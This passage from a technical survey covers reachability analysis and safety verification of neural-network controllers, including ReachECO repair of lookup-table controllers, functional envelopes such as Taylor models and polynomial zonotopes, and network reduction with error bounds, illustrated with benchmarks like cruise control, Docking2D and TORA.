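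A small version can control the running example. It has thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, three tables that each flip one bit, and the conversion u = 0.5c − 0.75, where c is the count. For x = 0.2, the thresholds give the bits 1, 1, 0. The tables flip them to 0, 0, 1, so c = 1 and u = −0.25. This is minus the midpoint of the cell [0, 0.5), as with rounding.

Training has to set both the stored answers and which bits each table reads. Small changes to a Boolean circuit either flip an output or do nothing, so the circuit has no useful gradient. Kresse and Lampert estimate a substitute gradient from the other answers stored in the same table.

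The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and all states in a box produce the same bits and therefore the same output. The circuit also does no floating-point arithmetic, so a verifier can reproduce its output exactly, without the rounding discrepancies that can invalidate proofs about ordinary networks.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this may change its behaviour everywhere and create new failures. Changing only the last action before the failure may be too late. In a cruise-control task that Kresse and colleagues study, full braking reduces the closing speed by 10 metres per second in each step of 0.1 seconds. Suppose the gap is 7.9 metres and closing at 40 metres per second. Stopping takes 8 metres, so even with full braking the gap shrinks to 4.4, 1.9 and 0.4 metres, and the cars collide in the fourth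 step. A repair has to change an earlier action, before the cars reach that gap and speed.

Their method, ReachECO, finds the step at which a different action can still help. It works on any controller with one action per cell and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forward in time, as BBReach does. A box fails if it can touch the unsafe set during the next step or end that step in the *losing set*, which contains states from which no available actions can keep the system safe. At the start, this set may contain only the unsafe states.
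2. For a failed box, try other actions. An action is acceptable only if every box it leads to also has an acceptable action, and so on until the search has passed the time of the original failure.
3. If no action works, go back to the box one step earlier and search one step further ahead. If every action leads only to losing states, add the box to the losing set, which saves work in later searches.
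4. When a search succeeds, store the acceptable actions as a constraint on the cells involved. A solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all constraints, preferring actions close to the original ones. If two constraints conflict, go back another step and look for alternatives.
5. Change the controller and repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

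Merging boxes can cause a spurious failure, so ReachECO recomputes a failed step without merging before it starts a repair. If the failure disappears, ReachECO leaves the controller unchanged and stops merging at that point.

For a controller made of lookup tables, the repair is a small additional circuit. It uses the threshold bits to detect when the input is in a repaired cell, looks up the stored correction, and adds it to the count. In the tiny controller above, a correction of +1 for the cell [0.5, 1] changes the output there from −0.75 to −0.25 and leaves all other outputs unchanged.

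### What the repair method guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of ReachECO. The first is soundness, which means that if ReachECO returns a controller, no trajectory from the start set enters the unsafe set within the stated time limit. If the reachable boxes stop spreading before that limit, the guarantee holds for all time.

The second property is that ReachECO always terminates. Each new constraint rules out the current controller, and there are only finitely many controllers because the numbers of cells and actions are finite. ReachECO sometimes discards old constraints to resolve a conflict, but only in favour of constraints that reach back to the start, which it never discards. It therefore cannot cycle through the same controllers forever. The theorem gives no useful limit on the running time, though, because the number of controllers can be very large. One of the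 tasks below has 40,000 cells and up to nine actions in each, which allows up to 9⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ controllers.

The third is completeness relative to the abstraction. Suppose some controller on the same cells would pass the same conservative safety check, using the final losing set, for the whole time limit. If the search tries that controller's actions and the solver does not time out, ReachECO will find a safe controller, though not necessarily the same one. Trying every possible action guarantees that the search includes those actions, but Kresse and colleagues call this "largely aspirational" because there can be so many possible actions. If ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist, perhaps on a finer grid or with a tighter model of the plant.

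### Results on three tasks

In the cruise-control task, ACC, a car must stay behind another that drives at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five lookup-table controllers, which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of 1,000 simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time from a start set covering about 96 percent of the states from which braking can prevent a crash. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carry a heavy penalty.

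They compared ReachECO with several methods that retrain the controller. Some of these require the exact losing set in advance:

| Method | Given the losing set | Time | States with a changed output | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | 19 s | 13% | Yes |
| Retraining, checked with BBReach | Yes | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Retraining a relu network, checked with NCubeV | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
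| Retraining a relu network with STLGym | No | 47 s | 41% | No |

Another method, REASSURE, patched the relu network of Teuber and colleagues and changed its behavior in only 1.2 percent of states, but their verification tool, NCubeV, cannot check the patched network. The relu network also crashed less often than most of the lookup-table controllers before any repair, so it needed less repair.

In the Docking2D benchmark, a spacecraft must approach a docking point while staying below a speed limit that drops as the distance shrinks. No entrant in the 2025 verification competition could prove safety for the full start set. Kresse and colleagues used a larger start set and followed the spacecraft until it docked, which took more than 850 control steps. ReachECO proved all three of their controllers safe in 15 to 65 minutes.

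One of these controllers needed no changes, and another needed changes in five cells. Before the repair, the third broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its roughly 689 million cells. None of the controllers lost reward, but the patch nearly doubled the size of the third controller's circuit, because the circuit must check for each repaired cell separately.

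Car2D requires a car to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells in 42 seconds and then proved the controller safe. The simulated cars almost never entered some of the repaired cells. Either the simulations had missed a rare danger there, or the danger existed only in the over-approximation and the repair changed a harmless action to make the proof succeed.

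### Control quality and the number of variables

Rounding discards information, which could worsen control. Kresse and Lampert tested this on five simulated robots, with ten trained controllers of each type. On four of the robots, including Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, the lookup tables beat standard networks or came within 2 percent of them. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, still ran but more slowly, with a median reward of 7,500 instead of 11,500.

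A larger controller, with 16 times as many tables per layer and 255 thresholds per input instead of 63, closed most of this gap and raised the median on HalfCheetah to 10,300. But the extra thresholds make verification harder. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs, so dividing each into four times as many intervals multiplies the number of possible cells by 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion. Kresse and Lampert measured only rewards in these experiments and proved nothing about safety.

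A verifier only has to visit the cells the system can reach, which is why Docking2D was feasible. But a box that crosses one cell border in each of n variables breaks into 2ⁿ pieces. That means 16 pieces for Docking2D's four variables, and it would mean 4,096 for the quadrotor's 12. All three ReachECO tasks have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

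Repair also becomes harder when it must look further ahead. On ACC with gaps of up to 30 metres, ReachECO could try 11 different actions at each step. It took 29 seconds when it added losing states to the losing set as it ran, and 163 seconds when it didn't. With gaps of up to 100 metres, some repairs had to look at least 11 steps ahead, and trying all 11 actions at each step was no longer feasible. Without knowing the losing set in advance, ReachECO succeeded there only because Kresse and colleagues restricted it to one action, full braking.

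## Envelopes that keep the link between state and output

A range envelope can give the exact range of a network's outputs and still make a safe loop look unsafe. In the running example with a single cell, the bound on the state grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step, because the envelope loop can combine the state x = 1 with the output for x = −1. After ten steps, the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, while the real state is at most 0.00098.

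Smaller cells reduce this error, but their number multiplies with every state variable. A *functional envelope* instead makes the bounds on the output depend on the state. Zonotopes, for instance, gave the band −x ± 0.5 for the running controller on [−1, 1]. Substituting this band into the plant gives

x⁺ in x + 0.5(−x ± 0.5) = 0.5x ± 0.25,

so the next state is at most 0.75 in size. The controller has no constant terms, so on a smaller set [−r, r] the band narrows to −x ± 0.5r. An analysis that recomputes the band for each new set therefore multiplies the bound by 0.75 at every step, which leaves 0.056 after ten steps. If it kept the original band, the bound would never fall below 0.5, because the error term ±0.25 would stay the same.

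The band −x ± 0.5 permits outputs between −1.5 and 1.5, more than the range envelope does, yet it gives a far better bound on the state. The three bands that backward linear bounds produced for this controller show the same effect:

| Envelope on [−1, 1] | Range of outputs | Growth of the state bound per step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1.5 | 57.7 |
| −0.5x ± 0.5 | [−1, 1] | 1 | 1 |
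| −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| −1.5x ± 0.5 | [−2, 2] | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Exact controller | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.00098 |

The band with the widest output range gives the exact result. Its upper edge touches the true output at x = 1, which produces the largest next state. The edge is loose at x = −1, but the next state from there is low enough that the overestimate doesn't raise the maximum. A tool that can adjust the slopes of its bounds should therefore choose them to tighten the bound on the next state rather than the output range.

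### A plant with two state variables

Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear system in continuous time:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

In matrix form, A = [−2 1; 1 −2], B = [0; 1] and K = [−3 −3]. The plant returns to the origin even with u = 0, and the controller is meant to make it return faster. The task is to find boxes |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ that the state cannot leave.

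Since the state moves continuously, it can leave a box only by crossing a face. On the right face, x₁ = ξ₁, the velocity ẋ₁ is at most −2ξ₁ + ξ₂, which is not positive as long as ξ₁/ξ₂ is at least 1/2. The control input does not appear in this condition. It matters on the top face, x₂ = ξ₂, where the result depends on how the analysis treats the controller:

- **Output range over the whole box.** The controller outputs 3ξ₂ at the state (0, −ξ₂), so the range envelope also permits that output at (0, ξ₂). There it gives ẋ₂ = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the state leaves the box. This happens for every box, and the method finds no invariant box at all.
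- **Output range on the face.** With x₂ fixed at ξ₂, the output lies in −3ξ₂ ± 3ξ₁. The plant's own x₁ adds at most ξ₁, so ẋ₂ is at most 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂. The method proves every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 1/2 and 5/4.
- **Output as a function of the state.** Substituting the formula for u gives ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂, which is at most 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ on the face. The upper limit on ξ₁/ξ₂ rises to 5/2, which is the true limit.

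Using the output's range over the whole box therefore gives a worse bound than having no controller. Bounding the output on each face separately is much better, but it still takes the worst case over x₁ twice. The plant pushes the state outwards most when x₁ = ξ₁, and the controller does so when x₁ = −ξ₁, which cannot both happen at once. Adding the coefficients 1 and −3 before finding the worst case avoids this error. For the box with ξ₁ = 2 and ξ₂ = 1, this lowers the bound on ẋ₂ from 3 to −1.

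Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for linear plants, combining the coefficients first gives bounds at least as tight as the face-by-face method. This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear plants, because the analysis then also needs bounds on how sensitive the plant is to each variable across the whole box. In a test on a vehicle model with four state variables, combining the coefficients was more accurate over short periods but lost accuracy later as these sensitivity bounds loosened. Intersecting the results of both methods gives bounds at least as tight as either.

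A digital controller reads the state only at intervals. Between readings, its output is still based on the last state it read, so the argument about faces also needs a bound on how far the state has moved since then.

### Inclusion functions

Both methods need to bound the network's output quickly on many boxes, such as the faces of a larger box. They can do this with inclusion functions, which return a lower and an upper bound on a function g for any box of inputs.

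The *minimal* inclusion function returns the exact smallest and largest values of g, but finding them requires solving an optimisation problem for every box. A *natural* inclusion function chains exact rules for simple operations such as addition and squaring. Its surplus width generally shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. Inclusion functions that use bounds on the derivatives of g are tighter on small boxes, because their surplus shrinks with the square of the width. Halving the width of a small box then removes about three quarters of the surplus instead of half.

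Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, construct an inclusion function for a network from the linear bounds of CROWN. Suppose CROWN has shown that

N(x) ≤ c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n + d

on a large box. The same formula also limits the output on any smaller box inside it, so a single CROWN run provides bounds for every face. Running CROWN again on a smaller box takes longer but gives tighter lines, and for a single point the bounds are exact. For a network with k layers of M neurons each, the computation grows as k²M³.

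### Linear bounds and linear programs

ReachLP, a method that Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed for linear plants in discrete time, uses the same kind of bounds. The plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu, and the method computes a limit on the next state in each of several directions. For a box, these directions are the coordinate axes. For each direction a, ReachLP proceeds as follows:

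1. Run CROWN on the current set to get an upper and a lower linear bound on every control input.
2. Check the sign of aB for each control input. If it is positive, a larger input pushes the state further in direction a, so use the upper bound. If it is negative, use the lower bound.
3. Substitute these bounds for u. The limit on the next state is now a linear function of x alone.
4. Maximise this function over the current set with a linear program.

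In the substitution in step 3, the controller's reaction to the state offsets the plant's own motion. In the running example, the substitution gives 0.5x + 0.25, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is 0.75. Bounded sensor noise and disturbances add worst-case terms. Using more directions gives a tighter set, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of directions.

Everett and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, an object that moves without friction and whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller has two hidden layers of five relu units and imitates an optimisation-based planner. They compared ReachLP with Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programming, a more powerful but slower kind of convex optimisation. The error in the table is the surplus area of the computed set, as a multiple of the smallest box around simulated states:

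| Method | Cells in the start set | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLP | 1 | 0.63 | 848 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 | 206 |
| ReachLP | 16 | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347.14 | 19.35 |

Without splitting the start set, ReachLP's bounds were too loose to prove that the object reaches a goal region in five steps while avoiding an obstacle. The other three versions proved it. Splitting almost eliminated the difference in accuracy between ReachLP and Reach-SDP, and ReachLP remained about 35 times faster. Its speed advantage grows with network depth. For networks with ten hidden layers of five units, ReachLP without splitting took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds.

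Jafarpour and colleagues later ran their own tool, ReachMM, on the same plant. ReachMM took 1.76 seconds to reach an area of 0.0099, while ReachLP with 16 equal cells took 3.15 seconds to reach 0.010. For linear plants, the two tools use the same bounds on the closed loop, so the gain must come from how ReachMM chooses its cells or from the implementation, rather than from a better envelope.

### Polynomials fitted to samples

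A pair of linear bounds leaves a wide gap where the network's output curves strongly. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, use a polynomial p and an error interval I instead, such that N(x) is in p(x) + I for every x in the current set. They compute both anew at each control step:

1. Evaluate the network at sample points and fit p to the results by least squares.
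2. Cover the current set with boxes. On each box, replace p with a tangent plane that differs from it by at most ε.
3. Find the largest and smallest difference between the network and these planes, using a mixed-integer solver combined with local search.
4. Widen the resulting interval by ε on both sides to get I.

The samples only determine the shape of p. If they miss an unusual part of the network, the solver finds a larger difference in step 3 and the envelope becomes wider, but it remains sound. Comparing a relu network with a curved polynomial directly is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, and Dutta and colleagues report that existing solvers cannot handle it even for tiny networks. The tangent planes keep the problem solvable by making every constraint linear.

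In the running example, all samples lie on the line −x, so the fit returns p(x) = −x and the solver proves that the difference is zero. The envelope is therefore exact on a single cell. The linear bands above are inexact because they approximate each of the two ReLU units separately, whereas the solver handles the whole network at once.

Dutta and colleagues showed the benefit on TORA, the cart on a spring with a weight moving inside it. Its controller has 300 neurons, and the start set was 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables. When they first combined Sherlock, a tool that computes a network's output range, with Flow*, a tool that moves sets through differential equations, the error became unmanageable after two control steps. With the polynomial envelope, the analysis covered 20 steps and more. The combination of Sherlock and Flow* also failed on all ten systems in their main comparison.

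One of their envelopes makes the reason visible. On a box that is 0.1 wide in each variable, the fitted polynomial for the TORA controller is

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001, and the network stays within 0.018 of it. The linear part varies by 0.43 across the box, so any range envelope there must be at least 0.39 wide. The band around the polynomial is less than 0.04 wide. The controller is almost linear on this box, and most of what looks like uncertainty in the range is a predictable response to the state.

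ReachNN, another tool from 2019, approximates the network with Bernstein polynomials computed from its values on a regular grid. It bounds the error using the greatest rate at which the network's output can change between grid points. Because it does not need to encode individual units, it also works for smooth activation functions.

### Taylor models passed through the layers

The pair (p, I) that Dutta and colleagues compute is a *Taylor model*. A Taylor model of a function f on a box D consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(z) is in p(z) + I for every z in D. Despite the name, p need not come from a Taylor series. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and keeps the terms up to a chosen degree. The new interval bounds the sum of the dropped terms and the products that involve the old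 intervals.

A tool can also use these rules to build the envelope layer by layer, as zonotope methods do, without fitting anything to the whole network. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR work this way. They assign each neuron a Taylor model that describes its value as a function of the state. Linear layers require only additions and multiplications by constants. At an activation function, the tool finds the range of the neuron's input, approximates the activation on that range by a polynomial with an error bound, and substitutes the input's polynomial into this approximation.

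Take the plant of the running example with the smooth controller u = −tanh(x), for x between −0.5 and 0.5. A Taylor polynomial of degree 3 gives

tanh(x) in x − x³/3 ± 0.0038,

and substituting it into the plant gives

x⁺ in 0.5x + x³/6 ± 0.0019.

At the next control step, this expression is the input to tanh. Cubing it produces powers up to x⁹. A tool with a degree limit of 3 keeps the terms up to x³ and bounds the rest, which add up to less than 0.0015 here. The variable x still stands for the start state, so the result after two steps links each end state to its start state.

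The tool Verisig 2.0 is for smooth activation functions such as tanh. It rewrites its Taylor models in better-suited coordinates so that their error intervals grow more slowly. Another tool, POLAR, can also handle ReLU because it can approximate activations with Bernstein polynomials, which do not need derivatives.

Even when an envelope keeps the link between state and output, the error can still grow once the state sets become wide. A wider state set makes the approximation of the activation function worse, which makes the next set wider still. POLAR's proof failed this way in the comparison with networks trained on cells.

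### Polynomial zonotopes

A Taylor model stores its errors as an interval for each quantity, so two errors that would cancel no longer do. A *polynomial zonotope* can track errors with variables of their own. It is a set of the form

{ m + Σᵢ (product of powers of α₁, …, α_p) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : every α and β between −1 and 1 }.

The vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are generators, as in an ordinary zonotope. The α variables represent the shared, possibly curved dependence, and the β variables represent independent errors. If the α variables appear only as first powers, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

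For the tanh controller, writing x = 0.5α gives the state and output together as

(0.5α, −0.5α + α³/24 + 0.0038β).

This is a thin curved strip. An ordinary zonotope is convex, so it would also have to cover the space between the curve and its chords.

Linear layers and polynomial plants turn one polynomial zonotope into another without any error. Other functions require an approximation, including relu. On [−1, 1], a parabola gives

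relu(z) in z/2 + z²/2 + 1/16 ± 1/16,

which has a quarter of the error of the best straight band. In the running controller, the squared terms of the two units cancel, leaving −x ± 1/8. The state bound then shrinks by a factor of 0.5625 per step and reaches 0.0032 after ten steps, compared with 0.056 for the zonotope's band.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much the representation contributes in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. They used six verification tasks involving damped oscillators, a pendulum and an orbiting body, none with a trained network. Simulations found no violations in any of the tasks. Interval arithmetic proved none of the six, while polynomial zonotopes with Taylor polynomials of degree 4 proved three. On the pendulum, the zonotope method also handled start sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as those handled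 by TMJets, a tool that uses Taylor models. However, TMJets gives a stronger guarantee because it covers the plant's continuous motion, while the zonotope method covers only a discrete-time version.

### Chebyshev polynomials for wide sets

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point. How far it remains accurate depends on the function's behaviour in the complex plane. On the real line, tanh is smooth and stays within [−1, 1], but it becomes infinite at ±iπ/2. These *poles* are about 1.57 from the origin, so the Taylor series around 0 diverges beyond that distance, including on the real line.

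The polynomial x − x³/3 is within 0.0038 of tanh on [−0.5, 0.5] and within 0.095 on [−1, 1]. On [−2, 2] the error reaches 1.6, and adding the next term of the Taylor series raises it to 2.6, so a range envelope would be tighter there.

A Chebyshev polynomial approximation instead matches the function at several points spread over the whole interval, more densely towards the ends. At the same degree, 3, its error for tanh on [−2, 2] is about 0.07. Xie and Alanwar use such approximations in polynomial zonotopes and leave the rest of the method unchanged. They certify the error by computing upper bounds from several formulas and keeping the smallest.

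They also prove how the two kinds of polynomial behave on an interval of half-width w whose centre is at distance d from the nearest poles. For Taylor polynomials, w = d is a barrier. Beyond it, raising the degree eventually makes the error grow without limit. For Chebyshev polynomials, if the poles lie directly above and below the centre, each additional degree divides the error by roughly

ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

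This number is greater than 1 for every width, so a higher degree always helps in the end. The degree needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to w/d on wide intervals. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has its nearest poles at ±iπ, so the interval [−4, 4] is beyond the barrier. The largest errors there are:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
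| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

Steeper sigmoids have poles closer to the real line. This matters for controllers that use a steep sigmoid to switch between two modes, since the barrier is tightest for sets centred on the switching point.

For TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor and Chebyshev bounds agreed to eight digits at the standard start set. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged the start set until each method failed to complete ten control steps. The Taylor version failed at 76.2 times the standard width with either degree 4 or degree 8, and the Chebyshev version of degree 4 failed at 102.2 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev. The Chebyshev version brought no gain for relu networks, because relu has a kink instead of poles. On the six tasks without networks, the Chebyshev version proved five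 and the Taylor version proved three.

These gains are much smaller than the differences for single functions suggest. On random tanh layers with wide inputs, the Taylor bounds were up to 46 times as wide as the Chebyshev bounds, but for the pendulum, the damped oscillator and a plant with a sigmoid switch, the largest start set grew by only 7 to 22 percent. Xie and Alanwar trace the remaining error to the boxes that their method draws around its error terms at each step, and better polynomials cannot remove that error. The gains also depend on how tight the Taylor version's error bounds are. An early version of the experiment showed gains of 33 to 38 percent, which fell to between 9 and 22 percent after they tightened those bounds. Splitting the start set also let the Taylor version match the Chebyshev version, but this took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs in their tests.

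### The price of accuracy

A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to (n + k)!/(n! k!) terms. This number grows quickly with both the degree and the number of state variables:

| State variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 1,820 |
| 200 | 201 | 20,301 | about 70 million |

Multiplying two polynomials combines every term of one with every term of the other, so the computation grows even faster. Tools limit the degree and move small terms into the error interval, which loses some of the dependence the polynomials were meant to preserve. Linear bounds avoid this growth. Jafarpour and colleagues applied theirs to a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables and reported that the more detailed functional methods generally do not scale to large systems.

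Proving the error bound can also take most of the computation time. Dutta and colleagues needed 37 seconds for 20 control steps from a TORA start set 0.1 wide in each variable, and Sherlock's search for the largest error took 80 percent of that time. The search took 93 percent of the time for a network with 500 neurons and a plant with three state variables. Fitting the polynomials took no more than 7 percent of the time on any of the ten systems.

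Every functional envelope loses accuracy as its region grows. Dutta and colleagues say a main limitation of their method is that large sets of initial states require either a wide error interval or a high-degree polynomial. They also found that the error can grow rapidly when trajectories move apart before they converge, even if the loop is stable in the long run. Splitting the region helps in both cases but again multiplies the number of cells.

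A verifier can reuse a table of output ranges at every step, but the tools in this section compute a functional envelope only for the current set of states. They must analyse the network again when that set moves, so a proof over 50 control steps requires at least 50 analyses for each cell of the start set.

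## Replacing the network by a smaller model with an error bound

A verifier can avoid analysing the network N again at every control step by comparing it once with a simpler model M over the whole region where the loop operates. If their outputs never differ by more than ρ in that region, N(x) lies in M(x) ± ρ, and the verifier can use only M and ρ at every later step. The polynomial envelopes have the same form, but M can also be a smaller network or a collection of linear functions.

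In the running example, M(x) = −0.9x differs from the controller by at most 0.1 on [−1, 1]. Substituting −0.9x ± 0.1 into the plant gives

x⁺ in 0.55x ± 0.05.

The bound on the state falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.38, and levels off at about 0.11. One comparison is therefore enough for every time step, but the constant margin prevents a proof that the state converges to 0.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023) computes ρ by joining the large and the small network into one. Both halves receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. Any tool that bounds a network's output can then bound the difference. Analysing the joined network is harder than analysing the large network alone, but it is done only once.

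In a test on a cruise control whose controller acts every 0.01 seconds, a network with two layers of 5 neurons replaced one with five layers of 20. The largest distance between the two networks' outputs, ρ, was 1.0234. Computing the reachable sets for 300 control steps took 1.099 seconds instead of 12.355. However, the published algorithm widens the small network's output set by only ρ/2 in each direction, which is too little because the outputs can differ by ρ. In the running example, half the margin would give outputs between −0.95 and 0.95, which omits the real output of −1 at x = 1. Using the full ρ corrects the error but makes the reachable sets wider.

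### Merging neurons into interval weights

In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) build the error bound into the smaller network itself. They divide the neurons of each hidden layer into groups and replace each group with one neuron. The new network's weights are intervals, and an evaluation may pick any value from each, so one input can lead to many outputs.

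If a group of n neurons feeds another group, the merged weight is

[n × smallest original weight, n × largest original weight].

The merged unit's bias is the interval from the smallest to the largest bias in the group, and the network's inputs and outputs are not merged. The factor n is necessary. Suppose two hidden units both have incoming and outgoing weights of 1. An input of 1 gives each unit the value 1, so the output is 2. Without the factor, the merged unit would have an outgoing weight of 1, and the output would be only 1.

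To see why the original output always remains possible, let v₁, …, vₙ be the values of the neurons in a group and v̄ their average. They contribute w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to a neuron in the next layer. The merged neuron can take the value v̄, and the weight

w = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)/v̄

then reproduces this contribution exactly. No vᵢ is negative after a relu, so w lies between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest. (If v̄ is 0, every vᵢ is 0 and any weight works.) On the receiving side, the interval weights let a merged neuron take every value between the smallest and largest in its group, including the average. The argument therefore carries over from layer to layer.

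A bad grouping can make the result useless. In the running example, the controller's two hidden units respond to opposite signs of x, and merging them loses that distinction. The merged unit has an incoming weight of [−1, 1] and an outgoing weight of [−2, 2], so the output can be anything between −2|x| and 2|x|, and the bound on the state doubles at every control step. With the single-cell range envelope, the bound grows by a factor of only 1.5 per step.

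Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal used a mixed-integer solver to compute output ranges for a collision avoidance network with six layers of 50 neurons. They tried sizes from 2 to 32 merged neurons, with 30 random groupings of each size. The solver's running time rose steeply with size, and it never finished on the original network. The upper bound on the output fell fastest over the first few increases in size. With 2 merged neurons, the bound varied by a factor of 2 depending on the grouping.

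*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) forms groups by merging the pair of neurons whose incoming weights differ least. The merged network has ordinary weights, and its output is never below the original's, so an upper limit proved for the small network also holds for the large one. If the proof fails, the method can split merged neurons again, as *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) explains.

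### Annotated interval networks in a closed loop

Under the scaling rule, merging neurons in steps can give a different result from merging them all at once. Three neurons with outgoing weights of 1 give a weight of 3 when merged together, but the interval [2, 4] when two are merged first and the third is added afterward. *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Lal and Prabhakar, 2023) avoids this by leaving the weights unscaled and storing the number of merged neurons as an annotation on each node. The result then depends only on the final grouping.

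The method analyses the annotated network using two ordinary networks, one with the lower ends of all the intervals and one with the upper ends. It represents the states as star sets and propagates them through both networks and then through a linear plant. If an input can be positive or negative, the method first splits the input set by sign, which can produce 2ⁿ parts for n inputs.

They tested the method on a linear version of TORA, the cart with a moving weight. The controller has three layers of 100 neurons, which they merged into 7 or 13 per layer. The ranges below are for the fourth state variable:

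| Control steps | Original network | 13 neurons per layer | 7 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.73 s, [2.64, 2.84] | 0.23 s, [5.0, 6.8 × 10⁶] | 0.11 s, [6.0, 3.1 × 10⁷] |
| 4 | 19.67 s, [3.25, 3.38] | 2.21 s, [0, 1.1 × 10¹³] | 0.47 s, [0, 2.3 × 10¹⁴] |
| 6 | 16.86 s, [2.80, 2.94] | 3.42 s, [0, 1.7 × 10¹⁹] | 0.96 s, [0, 1.7 × 10²¹] |

The smaller networks are much faster to analyse, but their ranges are far too wide to prove anything about a cart that moves by a few units. The ranges after two steps are also wrong, because they do not contain the original range.

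The likely cause is the theorem behind the two ordinary networks, which fails when later layers have negative weights. Suppose a hidden neuron h can have any value in [0, 1] and the output is 2 + wh, with w in [−1, 0]. The output can be as low as 1, when h = 1 and w = −1. But both networks return 2, because the lower one combines h = 0 with w = −1 and the upper one combines h = 1 with w = 0. For the lower bound, a sound method has to pair negative weights with the largest value of h, as interval arithmetic does.

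Refinement narrowed the bounds on four collision avoidance networks. With groups of eight neurons, the bound on one advisory's score was between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵, and each analysis took about 1.2 seconds. With pairs, the bound fell below the required 10¹² in all four networks, and each analysis took 4 to 6 seconds. These bounds depend on the same theorem.

### Merging for one region of inputs

Interval weights have to cover every possible input, including states the loop never visits. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) instead reduces the network for a given input region. The method uses interval arithmetic to bound each neuron's value over the region and finds groups of neurons whose values stay close together. It merges each group by removing its neurons and adding their possible contribution to the next layer's bias, which becomes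 an interval. The remaining weights are ordinary numbers, so most verifiers can handle the reduced network by treating the uncertain biases as extra inputs.

For the running controller on [0.5, 1], relu(−x) is always 0, so the method can remove that unit without error. On [−1, 1], removing both units leaves only the bias interval [−1, 1], which is the range envelope again.

The method starts with a strongly reduced network and restores neurons until the proof succeeds, returning to the original network if necessary. On one collision avoidance property, it kept 61 percent of the neurons and cut the average time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time taken to reduce the network. Interval-weight methods can shrink these networks much further, but Ladner and Althoff point to one that left 10 neurons but produced output sets with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

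A reduced network remains valid on every subset of its region, so a closed-loop analysis can reuse it. Ladner and Althoff tested this on a quadrotor that settles at a fixed altitude. They took the reachable set after 4 seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that region. The analysis then used the reduced network for 60 percent of the remaining control steps. Whenever the reachable set left the region, the analysis used the original network for one step. The final reachable set was only slightly larger than without the reduction.

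*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) applies similar merging to verifiers that must produce proofs of their results, since a proof about the merged network also holds for the original.

### Linear models with noise for continuous control

Some controllers act so often that their control steps are almost continuous. More frequent control usually improves performance, but it gives a step-by-step analysis more opportunities to accumulate error. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues consider the limiting case, in which the controller reacts at every instant. They replace the network in each cell by

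u = Ax + b + noise,

where the noise lies in a fixed interval. Substituting this into the plant gives an ordinary differential equation with a bounded disturbance, which existing reachability tools can handle.

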